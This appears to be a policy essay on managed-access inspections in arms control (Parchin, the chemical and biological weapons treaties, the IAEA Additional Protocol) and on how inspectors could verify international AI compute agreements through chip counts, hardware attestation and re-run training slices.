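Critics said that the confidential deal restricted the agency's ability to investigate. They had reason to ask who watched the sampling, because accounts differ. Western diplomats told Reuters that IAEA experts at Parchin would observe and oversee the Iranian technicians. But in The Times of Israel's news report *Iran*, an Iranian official, Najafi, said that no IAEA inspector had been allowed in to take samples or supervise the sampling. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin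 Site* gives an intermediate account, in which Iran took the samples under the inspectors' direction but without their physical presence.

The difference matters because some experts had defended the method on the assumption that inspectors would be present. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) expected inspectors to pick the exact spots, supply kits from the IAEA's own laboratory and watch closely while Iranian staff took the wipes. SIPRI's *Environmental sampling in Iran* (2016) called it unusual but technically sound for Iranian technicians to take wipes in the physical presence of inspectors.

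Cameras can replace part of that presence. With satellite positioning, they can show that a technician went to the right building and wiped the right wall, and kits from the IAEA make it harder to substitute a clean cloth. An inspector watching on a screen has more difficulty judging how firmly the technician wiped, and has to ask someone else to reach into a suspicious crack. Amano's assurance that the samples were authentic also does not establish that they came from the best places to look.

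Amano visited the building on 20 September, after the sampling. World Nuclear News' *IAEA accesses Iranian site* quotes him as saying he saw signs of recent renovation and no equipment. The Arms Control Association published an analysis arguing that no state could be confident of removing every trace of nuclear material from a place where the material had been used. That is reassuring if the suspected tests used uranium, but tests using only conventional explosives and a substitute metal would have left no nuclear traces.

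In its final assessment that December, the IAEA reported two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. It also concluded that Iran's work at the location since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened. Even if IAEA inspectors had taken every sample themselves, they would have arrived years late at a building that Iran had altered. This was a bigger problem than who took the samples, but the dispute had drawn attention away from it.

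### When does managed access work?

Managed access works best when inspectors can answer their question by measuring what goes in and what comes out. For example, under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors X-rayed two thin slices of the canisters that left the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk by rail, as Smithson describes. The slices were enough to show that a canister did not hold the first stage of a banned SS-20 missile, and the rest of its contents could stay hidden.

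A host can also undermine this approach by restricting the measurement. Officials who resisted weighing chemical agent at American storage sites cited safety, but Smithson objected that industry frequently weighed the same kind of container. Weighing a sealed container is much less intrusive than opening it, so a host that refuses both leaves inspectors with little evidence of its contents besides the label.

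The same sites held munitions whose contents inspectors wanted to confirm by sampling. American officials first proposed that inspectors tag only two munitions in each storage building, and the two sides settled on three for buildings where all the munitions held the same agent. The Americans insisted on three even for buildings that held two agents, although Smithson thought at least six were necessary. For the remaining munitions, inspectors had to rely on painted markings, which a cheat could easily change.

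Measuring flows helps less when the question concerns a past event or a hidden stockpile. The suspected tests at Parchin, for example, had ended years earlier. A stock of chemical shells may sit in a shed without anything entering or leaving. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought an undeclared stockpile was probably the easiest serious violation to carry out, because it needs little more than storage space.

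In such cases the result depends on whether the evidence survives the delay before inspectors arrive. Uranium particles can remain on a wall for years, but a lorry can remove a load of shells overnight. Chemical traces fall somewhere in between. Bailey and her colleagues suggested that a violator could dilute them, mask them with other chemicals or turn them into something less suspicious by washing. A five-day wait therefore does little harm to a check of a plant's uranium accounts, but it could defeat a search for a small stock of weapons.

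The soundness of a conclusion also depends on who controls the instruments. Inspectors can weigh a uranium cylinder themselves and repeat the measurement if they doubt it. When the host holds the sampling tool, inspectors need to choose the spot at the last moment, supply the equipment, watch continuously and seal the sample before anyone can swap it. The Carnegie Endowment expected each side at Parchin to keep its own samples from every location, so that either could check the other's result. A second sample helps expose tampering in the laboratory, but it doesn't correct the error if the technician wiped the wrong part of the wall.

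## Do limits on inspection win consent at home and abroad?

When the United States limits inspectors' access, other governments must accept that it has withheld something, and the Senate must believe that the remaining access will not expose American secrets. Both accepted the nuclear exclusion with little resistance. But American leaders rejected a nuclear test ban in 1999 and a protocol on biological weapons in 2001, even though both agreements limited what inspectors could see.

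### Why did other countries accept the exclusion?

The IAEA's members negotiated the model protocol in Committee 24, which met between July 1996 and April 1997. They argued repeatedly about which countries the protocol should cover. In October 1996 the five nuclear-weapon states wanted the protocol's title to mention only comprehensive agreements, under which a country opens all its peaceful nuclear material to inspection. None of the five has such an agreement, so the title would have left them out. The great majority of states opposed this wording, according to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history that the US Energy Department paid for.

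By January 1997 most of the five had agreed to accept some of the new measures. The committee's chairman then announced that countries with and without nuclear weapons would make their commitments with "a certain degree of parallelism". Each of the five would tell the IAEA's Board what it was prepared to accept before the Board voted on the model. Japan, supported by Germany, said it attached great importance to this promise.

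The Board met on 15 May 1997, heard all five statements and approved the model. The American statement was a letter from President Clinton, who promised to accept the whole protocol except where it involved "information or locations of direct national security significance". Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the members could not have reached a consensus without the statements.

The American protocol had two purposes. In *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, President George W. Bush told the Senate that the United States wanted to show that accepting the model protocol did not put other countries at a commercial disadvantage. Colin Powell wrote in the same document that the IAEA could use its access to develop methods for detecting secret programmes in countries without nuclear weapons. Powell also pointed out that the protocol contains "no arms control or disarmament undertakings", and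 neither Japan nor Germany expected the IAEA to catch the United States cheating.

The exclusion did little harm to the first purpose. A Japanese company that makes enrichment equipment wants its American rival to file the same reports and admit the same inspectors. It gains nothing commercially if inspectors also see a warhead factory. The two companies' burdens would become less equal if Washington excluded many civilian plants, which the Defense Department's broad reading of the exclusion might allow. The second purpose is less credible because the IAEA has so rarely visited American facilities.

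The other nuclear-weapon states had also offered less. Britain and France have no national security exclusion in their protocols, according to the James Martin Center, but they have less need of one because their protocols cover only activities linked to countries without nuclear weapons. Purely domestic activities are outside the protocols, whether or not they are secret. Russia and China promised information about their nuclear trade and cooperation with countries without nuclear weapons, but no visits.

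| State | Protocol in force | What it covers | Does it provide for IAEA visits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2009 | The full model, minus the national security exclusion | Yes |
| Britain | 2004, revised 2020 | Activities linked to countries without nuclear weapons | Yes |
| France | 2004 | Activities linked to countries without nuclear weapons | Yes |
| China | 2002 | Information on trade and cooperation with countries without nuclear weapons | No |
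| Russia | 2007 | Information on trade and cooperation with countries without nuclear weapons | No |
| India | 2014 | Information on nuclear exports | No |

India is not a member of the NPT and has agreed to inspection only at certain facilities. In Committee 24, India, Cuba and Pakistan had insisted that the model did not apply to countries like them. India's later protocol leaves out research, uranium mining and imports, all of which the model covers.

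### The complaint of discrimination

In July 1996 Egypt asked for the preamble to say that the new measures should apply in a "universal and non-discriminatory manner". The committee chose different wording. Under the model's foreword, each nuclear-weapon state identifies the measures it thinks would serve the protocol's aims, while a country with a comprehensive agreement has to accept all of them. Brazil had objected to letting states choose which measures to accept.

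Australia tried to narrow the privilege by having the five nuclear-weapon states consult the IAEA before choosing what to accept. China and Russia opposed this, and the chairman removed the phrase. Russia had also made the practical argument that the five should be left out because inspecting their vast number of nuclear facilities would be tremendously expensive. The complaint ended in a compromise in which the five accepted some inspection but decided for themselves how much.

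As of October 2024, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Syria and Venezuela had not begun to negotiate additional protocols, according to the James Martin Center. Some countries without nuclear weapons consider their existing inspections sufficient and the protocol an unnecessary burden. Egypt also wants Israel to join the NPT or the region to become free of nuclear weapons before it accepts a protocol. These objections concern unequal obligations in general. The American exclusion may add to the resentment, but giving it up would not remove either objection.

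### Did the American example bring in other countries?

Bush also told the Senate in 2002 that the American signature had been an important factor in many countries' decisions to accept the protocol. Of the countries that now have a protocol, only Australia had brought its own into force before the United States signed in June 1998. By the end of March 2002, 61 states had signed.

In the first volume of the Energy Department's history, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) report that 90 NPT members had protocols in force by March 2009, two months after the American protocol took effect, and that another 36 had signed one or obtained the Board's approval. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, counted 148 signatures. By October 2024 there were 155 signatures and 143 protocols in force.

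Most governments committed themselves while the United States had signed but not yet ratified its own protocol. Japan's protocol took effect in December 1999, nine years before the American one. The 15 countries that then made up the European Union, including Germany, brought theirs into force on the same day in April 2004. The US Senate had given its consent a month earlier, but the shared date suggests that the EU countries were following their own timetable.

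The American promise of 1997 probably mattered, because Japan and Germany said during the negotiations that they cared about parallel commitments. The effect of the signature is harder to measure. Bush was asking senators to approve the protocol, so he had good reason to emphasise its influence. The figures also include many countries with little nuclear industry, which had less reason to worry about American competitors.

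### Four decisions in Washington

At home, protections for secrets succeeded twice and failed twice at persuading officials and senators who distrusted an agreement.

| Agreement | Decision | Limits on access | Main objections or concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Senate consented in April 1997, 74–26 | Managed access, plus the Senate's own conditions | Violators could escape detection; inspectors could learn secrets |
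| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against | Managed access and restricted areas | Small tests could escape detection; the United States might need to test again |
| Biological weapons protocol | Bush administration rejected it in July 2001, before any Senate vote | Protections for unrelated information and some exclusions from declarations | Violators could escape detection; visits could expose secrets |
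| US Additional Protocol | Senate consented in March 2004, after a 19–0 committee vote | National security exclusion and managed access | Agencies might not be ready to protect secrets in time |

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention with 74 votes, only seven more than the 67 required when every senator votes. Managed access and the Senate's conditions may have persuaded some doubters, but the same rules also gave opponents an argument, because they give a host in Iran the same right to cover equipment as an American host.

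Limits on inspectors' access could not resolve the objections to the test-ban treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions. Opponents argued that another country could hide a small underground test, and letting inspectors see less would have made that easier. They also feared that the United States might one day need tests to keep its own weapons reliable, which was an objection to the ban itself.

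The Additional Protocol had no such trade-off. The United States can protect its secrets with a national security exclusion that countries without nuclear weapons cannot claim, so a senator could vote to protect a weapons laboratory in New Mexico without giving a suspected violator abroad the same protection. The protocol also did not restrict American nuclear weapons. It is therefore a poor guide to how the Senate would treat an agreement that restricted the United States and gave every party the same right to keep things from inspectors.

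### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add one, meeting in Geneva as the Ad Hoc Group. The working text grew to 343 pages, full of brackets marking disagreements. In 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced it with his own compromise text of a little over 200 pages.

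Tóth's text had three parts, according to the Arms Control Association: governments would declare certain biological facilities, an international organisation would visit to check those declarations, and it would also investigate suspected violations. Many visits would involve no accusation. Inspectors would pick some declared sites at random for "transparency visits", to encourage governments to declare their work accurately.

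A "clarification visit" would address a specific doubt, such as why a country had declared one vaccine plant but not a similar one nearby. Other members could ask about the second plant, and if the answer left them unsatisfied, the country could offer a visit. If it did not, the organisation could impose one. The Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* describes a long dispute over this power. Some governments opposed compulsory visits and visits to undeclared sites, while Western governments wanted both.

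The draft also let a host protect information unrelated to biological weapons during a visit. A country did not have to declare some parts of its biodefence work, meaning research on protection against biological attack. The United States had asked for several of the biodefence provisions.

Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001, saying in a speech that Washington could not support it "even with changes" (International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"*, 2001). Rissanen's *United States Rejects Protocol* (2001) called this a double rejection because it also ruled out further negotiation of such an agreement.

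### Could the protocol miss a violator and still expose secrets?

Mahley compared biology with chemistry. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so making them takes recognisable equipment, and economics concentrates production in a limited number of plants. The CWC could therefore require governments to declare all of these plants and open them to repeated inspection. An undeclared plant would be suspicious in itself.

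Almost any biological facility of a reasonable size could be turned to weapons work. Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that they frequently opened, closed or moved. A government could declare only some of them and inspectors could visit only a sample of those, which he called "twice-removed randomness".

Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 200 of them and receives 20 visits a year. If a violator picked a site at random, the chance of a visit there in any year would be one in 500. A sensible violator would work at one of the 9,800 undeclared sites, which the random visits would never reach. Most visits would also go to countries with large biological industries, and Mahley thought these countries were the least likely to cheat.

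He did not think greater access would solve the problem. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. A vaccine plant's fermenters might be equally suitable for making a vaccine or a weapon, and an inspector who sees them still does not know what the owner intends.

The same inspector could learn a good deal about the business. A plant's total capacity can show how large a market the company expects, and its equipment layout can show how it keeps costs down. A company would have to use the draft's protections extensively to hide all this, and it still couldn't be sure what visitors had inferred. The more it covered, the more suspicious it might look. Mahley feared that a rival company or government could then make accusations that the owner could disprove only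 by revealing secrets.

A senior official, speaking anonymously the same day, said that American agencies unanimously considered 37 points in the draft unacceptable. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) reports that the official said the protocol had "zero benefits" and would endanger biodefence, the intellectual property of drug and biotechnology companies, and international export controls.

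The drug companies' interests made this negotiation different from the one on chemical weapons. The chemical industry had accepted the CWC's inspection rules, but PhRMA, the trade association of the large American drug makers, had opposed routine visits to its members' plants, though it was more willing to accept inspections that followed a specific suspicion. The government's argument about trade secrets therefore reflected a real dispute with an important industry, although protecting companies was only one of the government's reasons.

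A visit could reveal a company's secrets and still fail to reveal cheating. The secrets may be visible all over its factory, while the evidence of a weapons programme may fit in a freezer at another address. But "zero benefits" is an overstatement. Mahley himself said that examining suspicious disease outbreaks was "an important capability for any Protocol regime", and complained that other governments wanted to restrict such investigations. He also used his figures to criticise random visits, and they are much less relevant to investigating a place that another government already suspects.

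On biodefence, he objected that the exclusions from declarations would let a violator hide significant work, but also that a complete declaration would make the risk to American secrets "truly unbearable". The United States had partly created this problem. It had the largest biodefence programme of any participant, and any exclusion wide enough to protect it would let other governments hide just as much.

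### How did supporters reply?

More than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had just endorsed Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. Two more did so the morning Mahley spoke. These governments included close American allies with their own drug industries and secrets. They may have judged the risks differently, or had less biodefence work to protect.

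Two weeks earlier, former ambassador James Leonard had admitted to a House subcommittee that the protocol was imperfect, but said that "our interests would be served and our security enhanced" by finishing it (International Information Programs, 2001). Other supporters said that the visits were meant to make relevant work more open, not to search for hidden weapons. A government that blocked a visit would also give other governments a reason to look more closely.

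This reply answers part of Mahley's argument. Regular visits to declared vaccine plants could make it harder for a government to pass off a weapons laboratory as a vaccine plant. But they would not reveal a small laboratory that nobody knew about, and supporters of the protocol had to rely on intelligence and investigations to find one.

Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected the draft too. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Neither could prove what Clinton would have done. Mahley was right that American negotiators had raised many of the same objections for years, but an administration can sign a text despite objecting to parts of it.

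Practical trials might have settled some of the argument. One proposal was for governments to hold joint practice visits at industrial and biodefence sites under the rules in Tóth's text, and to try out investigations later. These trials could have shown how much a visitor learned about a company's process. Like the British trials for the CWC, they would have shown less about how well a determined violator could hide.

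The talks collapsed after Mahley's speech. Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States. They could not agree on a final report because they disagreed about whether it should blame the United States. An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only participant that did not support the protocol at the July session.

Even without the American rejection, agreement was not certain. The Acronym Institute reported that China, Cuba and Pakistan had earlier treated Tóth's text as reference material and insisted on the old working text as the only basis for negotiation. China called his treatment of clarification visits, investigations and trade "one-sided". Some governments also wanted the protocol to replace existing export controls, a change the United States refused to consider.

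### What can the comparison show?

All four agreements limited what inspectors could see, so the presence of limits cannot explain why two succeeded and two failed. Limits may still be necessary, but these cases cannot test that because none lacked them. The closest example of a proposal without limits is the "open invitation" in the 1984 American draft. The United States backed away from it before the Senate had a treaty to vote on, which suggests that its own agencies would not have accepted it.

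The president's attitude explains more than limits on inspection do. Bush supported the Additional Protocol, and his administration rejected the biological weapons protocol before senators could consider it. But presidential support was not enough for the test-ban treaty. Clinton asked a Republican-majority Senate to approve both that treaty and the CWC, and 29 Republicans voted for the CWC but only four for the test ban.

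The agreements also required the United States to give up different things. It had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons when the Senate voted on the CWC, and the Additional Protocol did not affect its nuclear arsenal. The test ban would have ruled out nuclear testing, an option many senators wanted to keep. The biological weapons protocol would have opened a large biodefence programme and a wary drug industry to visits, without adding any new ban on weapons.

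Doubts about detection were important in both failures, but they had not stopped the CWC. One difference is that the CWC gave inspectors a limited set of chemical plants to visit regularly, even though hidden stockpiles remained hard to find. Mahley denied that biology offered a comparable starting point. If he was right, better rules for covering equipment could have reduced the harm from a visit without giving the United States a stronger reason to accept the visit.

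Senators also had more opportunity to shape the successful agreements than the test ban. They attached 28 conditions to the CWC, and the committee added terms to the Additional Protocol. The Senate voted on the test ban less than two weeks after its leaders scheduled the debate, which left little time to negotiate terms that might have won over opponents. In 2001 Mahley told the other delegations that the draft lacked provisions the United States needed for ratification. He conceded that such provisions could "theoretically allow abuse" by other countries, but expected any abuse to be obvious. India had written a refusal power and a ban on exporting samples into law the year before.

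The Constitution requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate to approve a treaty. After the elections of November 2026, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). If every senator votes and all the Democrats support a treaty, it will need 11 Republicans. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republicans who have led efforts to act on AI, but he sees no supermajority yet for rules as strong as he thinks necessary. He is writing about ordinary laws, which Congress can pass over a president's veto with two thirds of both houses, but the Senate cannot make a president negotiate or ratify a treaty.

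## What would AI inspectors need to see, and how could access be managed?

At the end of November 2026, no international agreement on AI provided for inspections. The United States and China had agreed only to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, which they announced after a summit in Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. Such an exchange would not let either government test the other's models.

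On 20 November President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing. The two presidents had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The written statements on the talks do not mention this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

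Trump has also given a reason to avoid inspections. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. Researchers have still described in some detail what inspectors would do if the two governments changed their minds.

### What would inspectors check?

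A developer trains an AI model by running data through thousands of specialised chips, sometimes for months. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, which is called *inference*. Engineers measure computing work, or *compute*, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications.

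An agreement might require countries to declare large training runs, cap the compute that a run may use, or test models before release. To enforce any of these rules, inspectors need to know where the chips are, because a developer could use a hidden data centre to break them. Under a declaration rule, inspectors also need to find out whether known data centres carried out undeclared large runs. A cap requires them to measure the compute each run used as well. Under a testing rule, they must confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer released.

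| Evidence | Rules that need it | What it could show | Secret at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and serial numbers | All three | Whether a site has more chips than the country declared | The country's total computing power; the location of military and intelligence data centres |
| Power use | Declaration, cap | Whether chips were busy when the log says they were idle | When a laboratory or agency is working hardest |
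| Workload logs | Declaration, cap | What each group of chips did, and for how long | Training methods, research plans and customers' business |
| Model weights | Testing | Whether the tested model and the released model are the same | The model itself |
| Test results | Testing | Whether the model has a dangerous ability | What the model could do for an attacker, and where its safeguards fail |
| Staff interviews | All three | Whether employees know of undeclared work | Research plans, classified projects and the names of key staff |

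The weights need the most protection because a spy who copies them has the finished product, whereas an inspector who walks through a chemical plant might remember only part of a process. Inspectors often don't need to read the weights. A computer can calculate a short code from a file, called a fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprints of the tested and released models match, the models are the same, and the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights.

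Power use is safer to disclose but less informative. A meter can show that chips were busy, but it can't reliably show whether they were training a new model or running an old one, especially if a government is trying to disguise the work.

### Inspectors in place of technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could check each other's AI work when the violator might be a well-funded government. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. They concluded that most of the approaches they studied needed years of research, but that on-site inspectors could often substitute for missing technology.

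A future chip might, for example, prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Until chips can protect their keys, inspectors could visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

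A visit by inspectors would provide assurance sooner than chips that report their location, but it would reveal more. An inspector who counts chips also sees the cooling system, the wiring and perhaps the customers' names, while a chip can report roughly where it is without anyone seeing inside the building. A government that signs an agreement before the location technology is ready therefore needs managed access more.

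Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to test a foreign model without its developer handing it over. The developer loads the weights into a protected part of a chip, and the other side loads its test. The chip runs only code that both sides have approved and releases only the result. But existing chips might not withstand an attack by a powerful government, and even a secure test is of limited use if it is bad at detecting dangerous abilities.

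*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six layers of checks. Security features inside the chips would record their work. Network taps attached to the cables would intercept data passing between chips, and sensors would measure quantities such as power. The other three layers rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The paper covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so the checks would not apply to smaller users.

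Each layer is supposed to be strong enough to verify compliance without the others. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. In practice, some could fail together. For example, a small, loyal team would neither call a whistleblower line nor confess in an interview. If those two layers always failed together, the chance of missing the violation would double to one in 32.

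The layers also differed widely in readiness. Baker and colleagues thought that whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a government could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers made substantial progress. An early agreement would therefore rely mainly on whistleblowers and interviews, whose effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

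### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, contains a complete draft agreement. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would have ruled out some models already in use at the time. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not.

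Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to send a new international technical body a register of these clusters, including locations and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction, so a country couldn't report chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

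To protect confidential information, the draft would let technical staff examine training data and code only under supervision, at the data centre or through a secure connection, and a log would record what they opened. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. Sensitive sites, such as an intelligence agency's data centre, could have more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. A researcher's own government could oversee an interview, which would protect its secrets but might discourage the researcher from admitting to a violation.

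These rules strictly limit what visitors may carry out of the building, but they don't address a larger risk for an American company, which is a break-in at the technical body's own computers. The technical body could ask for copies of a model during training, including the finished one. The draft promises "robust security practices" and leaves the details of monitoring to an annex. The company would have fewer new methods to lose, because monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list, but its training data and weights might still be valuable.

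American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present at the training site and approve each monitored run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes. A Chinese inspector could therefore block a run in Texas that was well under the cap, a power far beyond any that IAEA or OPCW inspectors have in the United States.

For suspected violations, the MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections modelled on the CWC's. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, approves them. The same article requires every member's consent for all the Council's "proactive" decisions. If this applies to challenge inspections, the two countries most likely to be suspected could each veto visits to their own data centres, which the CWC does not let them do.

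### From covered equipment to hardware that reports agreed facts

A sheet can hide a machine in a chemical plant, but secrets are harder to hide in a data centre because the same data may contain both the secret and the evidence inspectors need. For example, a record of a training run shows how much compute it used, but it may also show how the developer trained the model.

The equivalent of the sheet would be a device that reads the record and reports only an agreed fact. One design, known as FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, puts a secure processor next to the AI chip. It could work like this:

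1. The two governments agree on the fact they want to check, such as whether the chips did the work in the data centre's declaration.
2. Engineers from both sides examine the device for hidden functions.
3. The host installs it in an enclosure that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.
4. The device compares the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work.
5. It sends the inspectors a signed report that says "match" or "mismatch" and nothing else.

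A device beside the chip also avoids a trust problem. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, so China might not believe a report from a security feature inside those chips. Both countries could help design and check a separate device.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The later MIRI paper was more cautious about security features on the chips themselves. It found no significant recent progress and estimated that ideal versions would take another two to five years, or until 2027 to 2030. It assessed them against a government that would try to cheat but feared being caught. On that estimate, no ideal version would be ready for an agreement signed in 2026, although less secure ones might be.

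Limiting the connections between chips is closer to practical. During training, chips constantly exchange large sets of corrections to the weights, while a chatbot's answers take up very little data. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but allow only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer customers' questions, but it would struggle to join hundreds of other groups in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart believed this needed only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to check the cables, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

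If the corrections for one training step take up 200 gigabytes, sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes. A developer could compress them or send them less often, so inspectors would have to keep up with improvements in training over slow connections.

A group of chips with a slow outside connection can still train a model on its own. According to the MIRI paper, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A group of 128 could therefore do it in about three months. To enforce a cap as low as the one in the draft, inspectors would need the groups of chips to be smaller, or they would need another check.

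### From restricted samples to re-running a slice of training

Inspectors could apply the idea of restricted sample analysis to a data centre by repeating a small part of its work in a sealed facility that both countries trust:

1. While the chips are working, the data centre keeps a log and regularly saves the state of the model. It gives inspectors fingerprints of these files, but keeps the files.
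2. After the work is finished, the inspectors choose some slices of the log at random.
3. The host takes the code, data and saved model for those slices to the sealed facility. The fingerprints show whether anyone has changed them since.
4. Computers there repeat the work and compare the result with the next saved state.
5. The inspectors learn whether the results match, and both sides make sure that no data leaves the facility.

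The log also has to account for enough of the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s might claim to have spent a 30-day month on permitted work. At the speed the MIRI paper assumes, its chips could together reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 28 hours, or 4 percent of the month, so a forbidden run could fit in a gap of that size in the log.

Suppose instead that the host has filled those 28 hours with false entries, so the log has no gap. If inspectors divide the month into 1,000 slices of about 43 minutes, 39 of them will be false. A sealed facility with 100 similar chips, 1 percent of the data centre's total, could re-run ten slices in a month.

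| Chips in the sealed facility | Slices re-run in a month | Chance of choosing at least one false slice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 33% |
| 500 | 50 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 98% |

The case in the last row would require a second data centre a tenth as large as the first. The governments could build a smaller one and accept a greater risk of missing a violation, or let the inspectors take several months over each check. Checks that slow might be acceptable for an ordinary audit, but they would be poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model before its release.

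The table also holds only if every false slice fails the test. A cheat might prepare code and data that give the expected answer when inspectors repeat the work, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem. Honest results can also differ slightly when the work is repeated, because chips may round numbers or order their calculations differently. Inspectors therefore have to allow small differences, but not ones large enough to hide cheating.

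Ordinary computers can already repeat a calculation, but the sealed facility is harder to arrange. An American company would have to bring its model weights and code to a building that Chinese experts had helped to secure, and Chinese companies would face the same problem in reverse. Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Re-running work also would not reveal chips that a country never declared.

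### From random rooms to random racks

The simplest measure to copy from chemical weapons inspections is random selection. It suits data centres better than a laboratory with 15 different rooms, because data centres keep their chips in racks, tall cabinets that often look alike. The host would give inspectors a floor plan and an inventory. After arriving, the inspectors would choose some racks at random, and the host would cover the others. The inspectors would then count the chips in the open racks, compare serial numbers with the inventory and check the cables.

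The host could switch off screens and cover customers' labels, and guards could make sure nobody moved equipment between the choice of what to inspect and the inspection. None of this needs new technology, so inspectors could have started in 2026. Counting at several sites on the same day, or sealing racks after the count, would stop a host from moving chips between buildings to have them counted twice.

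Inspecting randomly chosen racks is much less useful for checking what the chips have been doing. Moving gas shells takes a lorry, but an operator can stop a program or send it to another data centre in seconds. Inspectors might open a rack and find the right number of chips running a harmless chatbot. They would still need to check logs or re-run parts of the computation to find out what the chips were doing the day before.

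Choosing racks at random, like choosing rooms at random, fails if the host can withhold some of them. If the host refused to open the Pentagon's racks, for example, it would have to offer alternative means that apply to those same racks, such as limiting their outside connections or measuring their power use.

### Who owns the secrets?

Most data centres are commercial, so inspectors would usually enter private property. If an owner refused entry, American officials would probably need a warrant, as they do for chemical inspections, and Congress would have to decide what evidence a judge should require. A warrant suits a single visit better than the continuous monitoring in the MIRI draft, which might need cameras and inspectors on site for years.

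The MIRI paper notes that the US government already keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American meat plants cannot slaughter animals without a government inspector present. These examples show that permanent inspection of private businesses is possible under American law. But those inspectors are American officials enforcing American safety rules, so the examples don't settle whether a judge would treat an inspector who also reports to Beijing the same way.

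A data centre can also hold secrets that belong to several companies. One company might own the building, another might own the chips, and a third might rent the chips to train a model on its customers' medical records. The building's owner could consent to a visit but might not have the right to reveal the other companies' information. An agreement would have to say who must consent and who pays if an inspector leaks a model, which could be worth far more than the data centre.

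The number of companies facing these problems depends on the smallest cluster the agreement covers. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s could include universities and small firms, while Baker and colleagues were concerned only with work on thousands of chips. A higher threshold would require fewer warrants and put fewer trade secrets at risk, but it would leave more computing power unchecked.

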